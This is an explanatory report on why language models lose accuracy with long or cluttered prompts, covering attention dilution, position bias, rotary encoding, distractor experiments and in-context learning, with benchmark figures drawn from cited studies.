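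| Documents | Share of attention output from the right document | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of a separate search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The search system in the last column uses the same base model but compares the question with each document separately, so adding documents can't cause dilution. It still lost most of its accuracy, because a larger collection contains more wrong documents that look right. Up to 1,000 documents, the two systems lose accuracy together. Dilution can explain only the gap between them beyond that point, and some of that gap may come from testing the model on collections far larger than any it saw in training.

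The gap is much wider on HotpotQA, another set of questions. With 10,000 documents, the search system scored 79.5% and the model 0.5%.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the questions in the table. Gollapudi and colleagues take this as evidence that the drop isn't specific to their model. But the search system also ended at 20.2%, so most of Gemini's decline could come from the extra lookalikes and only a few points from dilution.

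### Making scores grow with length

One remedy for weights that fade as the context grows is to make the scores grow too. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s ln n, where s is a number the model learns. In the toy case, this turns e^D into n^(sD), and the relevant token's weight becomes n^(sD) / (n^(sD) + n − 1). As the context grows, this weight approaches 1 if sD is above 1 and 0 if sD is below 1. With s = 0.168, the value Nakanishi starts from when converting an already trained model, a lead of 10 gives the relevant token 99% of the weight at 1,000 tokens and more at a million, but the weight still fades if the lead is less than about 6.

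Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a small model learn a separate multiplier for each input length and finding that the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work by Chiang and Cholak (2022). Nakanishi's model had 162 million parameters and trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. With the new formula, it could find needles in inputs about ten times as long, while the same model with ordinary softmax failed on all but short inputs. Switching to the new formula after training helped much less than training with it from the start.

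Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, give a theoretical reason for the logarithm. In their simplified model, multiplying attention scores by too small a number spreads attention almost evenly, and the tokens' representations become more alike. If the multiplier is too large, each token attends only to itself. The boundary between these two outcomes is at a multiplier proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. They note that Qwen models already scale scores this way, and that YaRN, a method for extending context windows, uses the square of the logarithm.

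Theorists disagree on how fast the multiplier should grow with the number of tokens, n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a multiplier of n^(2/(d−1)), where d is the dimension of the space the tokens lie in. If d is 128, a common size for an attention head, this grows by only about 11% between a thousand tokens and a million, while ln n doubles. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how tokens spread out as a text gets longer. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that no single multiplier can suit every head, which seems plausible if only a few heads do most of the retrieval.

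Gollapudi and colleagues tried two remedies on their own model. On HotpotQA with 10,000 documents, logarithmic scaling raised accuracy from 0.5% to about 57%. The other remedy, in which a middle layer shortlisted 256 documents and later layers attended only to those, raised accuracy to 78.5%, one percentage point below the search system. Both remedies counteract dilution and recovered most of the lost accuracy, which is better evidence that dilution caused the loss than the falling share of attention alone. Another possible remedy is to replace softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), such attention need not spread out at all as the text grows.

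### Lost in the middle

Dilution alone would affect every position equally. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lost in the Middle* that the position of information strongly affected how well models of the time used it. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches a search system could find that did not. They then varied the position of the answer passage. A model that used the whole prompt equally well would have scored the same at every position.

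Most models did best when the answer was at the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 88.3% when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received no documents. When the right passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, its score could fall below the 56.1% it got with no documents. Thirty passages come to about 3,000 tokens, or five pages of the contract, so the problem occurred even without very long inputs.

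A second test used almost no natural language. The prompt listed pairs of random codes, and the model had to return the partner of a given code. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly wherever the pair appeared in the list. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs, although the task required only an exact match.

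The curve isn't always U-shaped. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did better only with facts near the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did better with facts near either end. *HELMET* (2024), which extended the test to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally used the most recent text best. On its long inputs, they often used facts in the middle better than facts at the start.

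### Where the curve comes from

One explanation is the causal mask, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can pass information to every later token, and each of those can pass it on again in the next layer, while tokens further along have fewer such routes. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates the effect for an untrained model, which spreads its attention evenly. A token's influence on the end of the text is proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!, where x is the token's position as a fraction of the text and H is the number of layers. With one layer, all positions have equal influence. With two, the relative influence is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way in, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 at 90%. With three, it is 10.6 at 1% and 0.24 halfway.

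This explains why the start has an advantage. The end has one because residual connections carry each token's representation past every layer unchanged, which gives the last token a direct route to the output. Chowdhury found the predicted U shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters. The trained version had the same overall shape, with additional spikes at the boundaries between documents.

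These measurements show how strongly a small change in each input token would affect the output but, as Chowdhury acknowledges, not whether the model answers correctly. Liu and colleagues have some evidence on accuracy from Flan-UL2, a model whose input stage has no causal mask, so every input token can attend to later ones too. On inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. That fits the explanation, but the U appeared on longer inputs, so the mask can't be the whole cause.

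Another explanation is the way models encode position. Most open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. When the model multiplies a query at position m by a key at position n, the score depends on their positions only through the distance m − n. Each pair of entries contributes a term of the form |q||k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ), where φ is the angle between them before rotation and θ is the speed of rotation, which differs from pair to pair. When two tokens are close together, these terms can reinforce each other. Over long distances, some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel and the total score tends to shrink, which favors recent text.

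Chowdhury removed RoPE from the untrained model and got almost the same curve, so RoPE does not create the initial bias. It may still add to the bias in trained models, since changing it improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa.

Attention sinks are a weaker explanation for why models make better use of text at the start of the context. They put a lot of weight on the first token, but that token carries little information, so a model could have a strong sink and still use the first few pages of a contract badly.

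Training data could also teach the bias. Predicting the next word of ordinary text depends mostly on the last few sentences, which favours the end. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, uses examples that usually put the task at the beginning, which could favour the start. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of instruction tuning by comparing the model MPT-30B before and after it. Both versions showed the U-shaped pattern, and tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. If the data are responsible, the model must learn the bias before instruction tuning, perhaps from web pages where a question comes first and the answers follow.

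### The curve in newer models

The mask and residual connections do not fully determine the curve, because they are standard parts of language models and the curve is much weaker in current ones. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller differences in a similar test with 20 documents. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Most models still had a faint U-shaped curve.

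The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues used random documents as filler, which makes the right document easier to recognise than in the 2023 test, where the filler was the closest wrong matches. They also had only 500 questions per language, so a gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, though a drop of 20 points would still have been obvious. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic, so results in English may understate the problem in other languages.

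Models scored more evenly across positions when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, plausibly because a model can quote a useful passage in its reasoning, copying it from the middle of the context to the end. Writing out the reasoning requires extra output, and the model still has to find the passage first.

Twenty documents fill only a small part of a modern context window. For inputs near a million tokens, the best evidence is indirect. GPT-4.1 could already find a single needle at every position, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on MRCR makes it unlikely that the model often misses information in the middle of its input. Neither result rules out a position effect when a model has to combine facts from several places.

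Order has a clearer effect when a model has to choose between options. Li and colleagues moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5.2's score on Chinese questions varied by 20.8 points when it answered without its extended thinking mode. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models as judges of paired answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Qwen3 8B's choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 percentage points. The departure was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and above 5 for the newer GPT-5.4. A model can have these biases in choosing even if it has no trouble finding text.

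### Stretching a window is cheap

A RoPE model trained on 2,048 tokens has not been trained on the rotations for position 16,000, and it tends to break down there. Position interpolation avoids this by scaling positions down to the range used in training. To extend the window eightfold, the developer divides every position by eight, so token 16,000 gets the rotation for position 2,000. Neighbouring tokens are then an eighth of a step apart, and a short period of further training lets the model adjust. LongChat-13B, one of the models in the 2023 test, was extended from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens in this way. Another method slows the rotation, and YaRN also changes how sharply the model's attention is concentrated on particular tokens.

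MPT-30B represents distance differently, but extending its context also took little additional training. It trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on 50 billion more, about 5% extra, in sequences of 8,192. DeepSeek-V3 used an even smaller share of its training budget for extension.

The longer windows did not lead models to use the text better. OpenAI sold GPT-3.5 Turbo with windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. On prompts that fit both, Liu and colleagues found that the two versions had almost identical accuracy wherever the relevant information appeared. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B retrieved facts with largely the same attention heads after further training had extended its window from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens.

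### Distant pairs are rare

Using a long context means connecting tokens that are far apart, and training offers few examples of this. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the token pairs at each distance. A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs that are i tokens apart. If the 200,000-token contract were a single training example, it would contain 199,999 pairs of adjacent tokens but only about 4,000 pairs separated by 196,000 tokens, roughly the distance between the manager's question and the definition on page 6. Documents shorter than 196,000 tokens contain no pairs that far apart.

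Distant pairs of tokens become scarce well within the training length. An and colleagues examined sequences of up to 2,048 tokens in SlimPajama, a public training dataset, and found that fewer than 20% of token pairs were at least 1,024 tokens apart and fewer than 5% were at least 1,536 tokens apart.

To test whether the number of distant token pairs seen in training affects performance, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and one with 4,096. Every 10 billion tokens, they measured each model's effective length, the longest input in which it could find at least two of four needles. The model with the larger window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But when they plotted effective length against how often each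 model had seen pairs at that distance, the two curves nearly coincided. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after seeing about 100 billion pairs that far apart.

Two small models are weak evidence for a general law, but An and colleagues also tested the idea on large ones. Their method, STRING, relabels long distances as shorter, more common ones while the model is running. In a sequence of nine tokens, the distances from the last token to each token, including itself, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING discards the rare values 6, 7 and 8 and relabels the row as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. It then adds a small constant to the first six values so that the nearest tokens still count as nearest.

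Without further training, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 66.6% to 81.7% and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7% to 84.6%. Both models must already have been able to use distant text, but unfamiliar distances had interfered. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's score on RULER's word-counting tasks rose only from 36.2% to 37.6%.

Rare distances may also explain why the U-shaped curve changes on long inputs. An and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that most needle failures occurred in the first third of the text, the part furthest from a question at the end. This agrees with the results in *HELMET*. Placing information at the start seems to have helped models of that generation in a five-page prompt but hurt them in a two-hundred-page one.

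### What longer training buys

The obvious remedy is to train on more long documents. This can work, as the dedicated long-context stage in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* showed, but it can also have drawbacks.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books. They varied only the context window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on short language-understanding tasks and on knowledge questions peaked with a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones. The models predicted ordinary text best at around 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes.

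Their explanation is that a model with more relevant text in view during training can take a fact from that text instead of storing it in its weights, so it has fewer facts available when the text is absent. In a control experiment, they kept the sequences long but removed the useful distant text, and both the early gain and the later decline disappeared, which fits this explanation. The tests all used short inputs, so they don't measure how much training on long sequences helps with long documents. The models were also tiny by current standards, but released models show a similar difference. The long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and of OLMo 3, an open model, score lower than their short-window versions on ordinary benchmarks, despite having trained on more data.

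Reinforcement learning could help with the shortage of distant pairs. A developer can write questions that depend on a passage near the start of a long file and reward the model only for correct answers. Ordinary next-word prediction gives such passages little weight because nearby text is usually enough to predict the next word.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much this has contributed to the improvements of 2025 and 2026. An and colleagues point out that even most open models come without a usable account of their training data, and the developers of the leading closed models disclose less. But GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on MRCR shows that models can get better at using context while input length stays the same.

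## How irrelevant text and task difficulty lower accuracy

Adding a hundred pages to a contract makes the prompt longer, adds clauses that resemble the relevant one, and may spread the answer over more places, so the model has more to combine. Most long-context tests increase all three together, which makes it hard to tell why accuracy falls. Several experiments that varied one factor and held the others fixed suggest that length alone greatly lowers accuracy in small models but usually has little effect on large ones, and that similar but irrelevant passages and scattered evidence do more harm than length.

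### Adding length and nothing else

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and an artificial task that gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

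In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any slip counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, the open model Llama 3.1 8B still copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, so it was much worse at using text that it could still find when asked.

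Essays used as filler might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were still 30,000 positions apart. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | Llama, essays | Llama, blanks | Llama, masked | GPT-4o, blanks | Gemini 2.0, blanks |
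|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| Exam questions | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Programming | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

Masked filler takes no share of the attention, so dilution can't explain the losses in that column. The likely cause is the distance between evidence and question, which fits An and colleagues' finding that models handle distances badly if those distances were rare in training. In another version, Du and colleagues put the blanks before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. Llama still lost between 7 and 20 points, but the blanks in this version weren't masked, so they did take a share of the attention.

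"Length alone" therefore seems to refer to two causes, distance in one experiment and extra tokens in the other. If the filler were both masked and placed before the evidence, a model with rotary position encoding would do almost the same computation as with no filler, because position affects its attention scores only through the distance between tokens.

The large losses are also confined to small models, except for Anthropic's Claude. A version from before mid-2025 fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions with 30,000 blanks. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude was probably declining to answer or answering in the wrong form. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points at this length, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on mathematics, which suggests that changes of this size don't mean much. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on the closed models, so some of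 those models' losses could come from failing to find the evidence.

The proposed remedy is to have the model recite the evidence before solving the problem. The model first receives the long text with an instruction to copy out everything relevant. It then receives a new prompt containing only the copied passages and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The gain was much smaller for GPT-4o on the two question-answering tasks from RULER. On the harder task, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000.

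Reciting also removes the irrelevant documents that RULER puts in the prompt, so GPT-4o's gain may come as much from having fewer distractors as from a shorter input. The method only works if the first step finds all the relevant text. If the model copies clause 14.2 but misses the amendment, the second prompt won't include the ninety days.

### One irrelevant sentence

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even in prompts of a few hundred words, where length isn't a problem. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems. For example, a problem about how many apples a girl has left might also give her brother's age. Accuracy fell substantially on the resulting test, GSM-IC, according to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026). A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported accuracy losses of up to 65% from a single irrelevant clause, according to Akimitsu's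 *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Both tests used models that are now at least two years old.

These errors are a form of over-weighting the context. The added sentence has no bearing on the answer, so a model that changes its answer has given the sentence weight merely because it is there. Giving weight to everything in the prompt is usually sensible, because nearly every number in a school problem matters and people seldom put things in a prompt for no reason.

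The effect appears even when the answer needs no reasoning. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how text placed before "The capital of Germany is" changed the score a model gives to "Berlin" before it converts scores to probabilities. A sentence stating the answer raised the score by 4.8. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer to give. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1. If the scores of the other words had stayed the same, this drop would cut Berlin's odds to about a third.

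Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss to a small set of attention heads that shift attention from the question to the irrelevant text. Blocking about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of useful context. The five models are small and old (one is GPT-2 XL, from 2019), so we can infer little about current systems from these particular heads.

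Akimitsu's own experiment is better evidence about current models. It tests them on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The median problem is 226 words long, and the median added passage is 37. Across 38 models, the passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59%. Thirty-seven of the models did worse with it, and the other hardly changed. The models generally still gave a full explanation leading to their answer, so a reader would have had no obvious sign of an error.

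A prompt of under 300 words fits easily within all of these models' context windows, so the content of the passage must be responsible for the drop in accuracy. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data, although researchers can request them, so outsiders can't easily check that the added passages leave the answers unchanged. If a few passages made their problems ambiguous, some of the 12-point drop would come from that ambiguity and not from the models.

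### Lookalikes in long inputs

*Context Rot*, a study by Hong and colleagues at Chroma, examines distractors and length together in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells a database for retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. But the researchers published their code, and the tests are simple enough for others to repeat.

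Hong and colleagues first varied how closely the needle resembled the question. For each question, they wrote eight needles that gave the answer in different words, and measured the resemblance with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. On short inputs, the better models succeeded even with the least similar needles, so the wording alone wasn't too hard for them. As the input grew, scores fell faster for the less similar needles. Hong and colleagues point out that most of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, whereas their own questions were meant not to.

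The researchers next added distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer but don't correctly answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate, and the needle, the sentence containing the answer, said to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice instead, and another gave a classmate's advice that the writer no longer believed. A single distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. Some distractors lowered scores far more than others. The Claude models tended to say that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a wrong one confidently. For a manager reading about a notice period, getting no answer is much less dangerous than getting a wrong one.

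*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy stayed at 100% with up to 100 distractor sentences giving other codes, such as a "backup code". When one of 50 distractors matched the right sentence in everything except the number, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. But a model has no basis for choosing between sentences that differ only in the number, and guessing would be right 50% of the time with one matching distractor and 33% with two. With only 15 trials at each setting, the results are consistent with guessing, so they are better evidence about the effect of contradictory text than about distraction.

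Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found that a distractor's similarity to the problem matters only when the model could mistake the distractor for the text it needs. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, keeping each problem fixed and changing how the prompt presented it. Adding mathematics problems on the same topic but with a different operation lowered accuracy on the target problem. In problems made of linked statements, similar distractors did not lower accuracy, because the names in the question identified the right chain. The manager can apply this by asking "What notice must the customer give to end the contract?", which excludes the audit and price-change clauses, instead of "What is the notice period?", which does not.

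The order of the filler also affects accuracy. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models on intact essays and on the same essays with all their sentences shuffled. All 18 did better with the shuffled text, even though a stray sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay. Hong and colleagues offer no firm explanation. Shuffling text that the model needs, however, lowers accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues mixed together the steps of several mathematics problems without adding any text, accuracy on the target problem fell from 89.5% to 55.1%.

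Hong and colleagues also tested models on full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens and on excerpts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the excerpts. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. This comparison resembles everyday use more than the others do, but it simultaneously changes the length, the distractors and the need to search.

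The last test asked models to copy a text that repeated one word, with a single different word somewhere in it, such as "apples" in a long run of "apple". Every model's scores fell as the text grew from 25 to 10,000 words. This is weaker evidence about reading long inputs, because the output grows too. Scores depend on how many edits would turn the copy into the original, so one slip in 10,000 words barely lowers the score. But many models stopped early or repeated the word until they reached their output limit. Some Gemini models wrote words that weren't in the text. Hong and colleagues had switched hidden reasoning off or set it to its minimum, which probably made counting the words harder.

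### Scattered facts and dependent steps

Questions about a text of a given length can differ greatly in difficulty. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, describe the difference with three quantities:

- scope = tokens of evidence / all tokens in the input
- dispersion = other text between the first and last piece of evidence / all other text in the input
- depth = number of steps in the longest chain of steps that depend on one another

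One example is the question of what the customer will still owe after giving notice. If the evidence takes up about 600 of the 200,000 tokens, the scope is 0.3%. The evidence stretches from the definition on page 6 to the amendment on page 271, so the dispersion is about 0.88. The depth is three because the model has to read the facts, work out the end date from them and then calculate the fees up to that date. A question about the definition of "day" has a depth of one and no dispersion.

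Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on them. They estimated the effects of scope, length, depth and dispersion separately, holding the others constant. Among questions on the same task, moving from the lower to the upper quartile was associated with a loss of 2.1 points for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. The loss for length was 2.0 points when the evidence was widely spread and 1.1 points when it was close together.

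These effects are modest, and Qin and colleagues overstate them in the abstract when they write that performance "degrades sharply" with length on dispersed evidence. The effects do accumulate, however. The 164 questions that were above the median on all three quantities, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average, while those above the median on none scored 2.2 points above it. The best predictor of a score was the task the question came from. Adding length to a prediction based on task and model reduced the error by less than 0.1%, and adding the three other quantities reduced it by a further 0.6%.

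The true effects may be larger. Qin and colleagues filtered many of the questions, keeping only those that a Gemini model answered correctly three times out of three from the evidence alone, which removed the hardest reasoning. Their measure of depth is also noisy, since two models that drew up the chains of steps agreed on the depth only 66% of the time. However, because they compared different questions instead of altering the same ones, something else about the deep or scattered questions could explain the lower scores.

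In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested the same questions with different amounts of irrelevant text. They kept a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and added unrelated passages until the prompt reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where the answer is in one passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine two. They explain that the useful text gets a share of attention equal to its share of the tokens, and that success depends on this share for one-step questions and on its square for two-step questions. That would cut accuracy to an eighth of its original level on SQuAD and a sixty-fourth on HotpotQA. These are much larger drops than those measured, so attention must be far more selective than the explanation assumes.

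The wide gap between the two tasks may also have a simpler cause. A 256-token passage chosen because it contains the answer can easily leave out the other passage that a HotpotQA question needs. The model then has to guess, which is easier when the prompt contains names from only one passage. Still, the experiment shows that GPT-4.1 could lose almost half its accuracy within four pages.

Accuracy can also fall when a model has to judge a large number of short items. In *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance*, Esmi, Nezhad-Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 to pick out the vegetarian dishes from up to 1,000 recipes. Accuracy mostly held steady as the list grew, and GPT-5's stayed above 97%. They also asked the models to identify signs of depression in up to 20,000 Twitter posts, half of which showed them. At 20,000 posts, or about 300,000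 tokens, all four models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

About 95% of the posts GPT-5 listed were correct, which suggests it could still tell which posts qualified. With 10,000 posts to find, an accuracy of at most 53% means it listed fewer than 700. It seems to have picked a few hundred clear cases and stopped. The recipes called for a list of 100 numbers and the posts for a list of 10,000, so the collapse may have more to do with how much the models would write than with how much they could read. The paper has other weaknesses too. It prints the wrong prompt for the Twitter task, and it gives GPT-4 a window of about 32,000 tokens, far too small for the full set.

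An answer about the contract is more likely to need checking when other clauses could be mistaken for it, or when the relevant passage shares little wording with the question. Page count is a poor guide. The evidence is strongest for the similar clauses, because experimenters have added such text to otherwise identical prompts. Answers that depend on several distant clauses, or on one calculation feeding another, are also worth checking, although each of these factors has only a small measured effect on its own in recent models. Very long lists are risky even when each item is easy.

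### Newer models and reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old, or that answered without reasoning first, and the findings about length alone largely do not hold for newer models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), the closest repeat on newer models, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's average score changed by less than one point on every test, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1 points.

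Average accuracy hides the fact that filler makes some questions harder and others easier. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question without the filler and 20 with it, and corrected for chance variation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4 lost 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions but improved on others. GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 points on its worst-affected tenth. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of a set of graduate-level science questions. As few as ten made-up tokens could cause such changes, so the filler didn't need to be long, although longer filler generally made the changes larger.

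Different models went wrong on different questions, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero. Asking two models the same question therefore gives a fair chance of catching this kind of error.

Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to the lowest reasoning setting sharply reduced the instability, but going from medium to high did not further improve results on the worst-affected questions. At the high setting, arithmetic errors had largely disappeared, and the remaining failures were mostly cases of solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

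Reasoning seems to protect less well against text that looks relevant. In Akimitsu's experiment, the misleading passage lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and 13.9 points for those with no reasoning mode, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy with and without the passage, but the passage still lowered it by about as much. Hong and colleagues found that thinking modes improved scores on both the full chat histories and the excerpts, but did not eliminate the difference between them. Made-up words are easy for a reasoning model to dismiss, while a plausible economic detail can mislead its reasoning.

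There is little evidence for models from the second half of 2026. Qin and colleagues found that scope, depth and dispersion mattered even when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, but they tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are not the strongest models of their generation. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score covers only cases where the context contains lookalikes and the request specifies exactly which one is wanted. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the blank-filler test or of *Context Rot* on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The blank-filler test would be cheap to repeat, since running 1,000 exam questions with 30,000 tokens of blanks each through Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $240 for input at the list price.

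## Learning new tasks and new knowledge from the prompt

A prompt can teach a model a way of sorting film reviews, the rules of an invented game, or a contract's scheme for compensating customers after outages. Models have picked up simple tasks from a handful of examples since GPT-3, though researchers still disagree about how much of this is learning. Learning a whole new body of rules is much harder. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about a quarter of the tasks on CL-bench, which tests this ability, in July 2026.

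### Continuing a pattern

The best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions a character with the invented name "Vex Tarn" and, pages later, the word "Vex" comes up again. The sequence is A B ... A, and the model should predict B. If each word is one token, it works like this:

1. At the first "Tarn", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record to Tarn's representation that the previous token was "Vex".
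2. At the second "Vex", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches any token with the record "previous token was Vex".
3. The first "Tarn" matches, so it gets most of that head's attention.
4. The head copies "Tarn" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The name can be new to the model, because the match depends only on what came before. The process needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

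*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how these heads form. Early in training, models with two or more layers suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads appeared at the same time. One-layer models showed no such sudden improvement. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

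A model can label a review it has not seen before, which literal copying can't explain. An induction head might match similar tokens as well as identical ones, so that a new enthusiastic review leads it to the label of an earlier enthusiastic review. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested a rival explanation, that models rely on function-vector heads. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite word". In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, disabling them hurt learning from examples more than disabling induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

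### Recognising a task or learning it

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with the labels reversed, then a fifth for the model to label:

- "A joy from start to finish": negative
- "I walked out after ten minutes": positive
- "The best film of the year": negative
- "Dull and far too long": positive
- "A moving, beautiful story": ?

A model that only recognises the task identifies it as sentiment classification from the film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", so it answers "positive". A model that learns from the examples answers "negative". Other ways of labelling the examples also distinguish the two hypotheses. The table shows the accuracy each hypothesis predicts, measured against the true sentiment or, in the last row, against the rule in the examples.

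| Labels in the examples | Model only recognises the task | Model relies only on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50% |
| Reversed | High | Near 0% |
| Consistent but meaningless ("foo", "bar") | About 50% | High |

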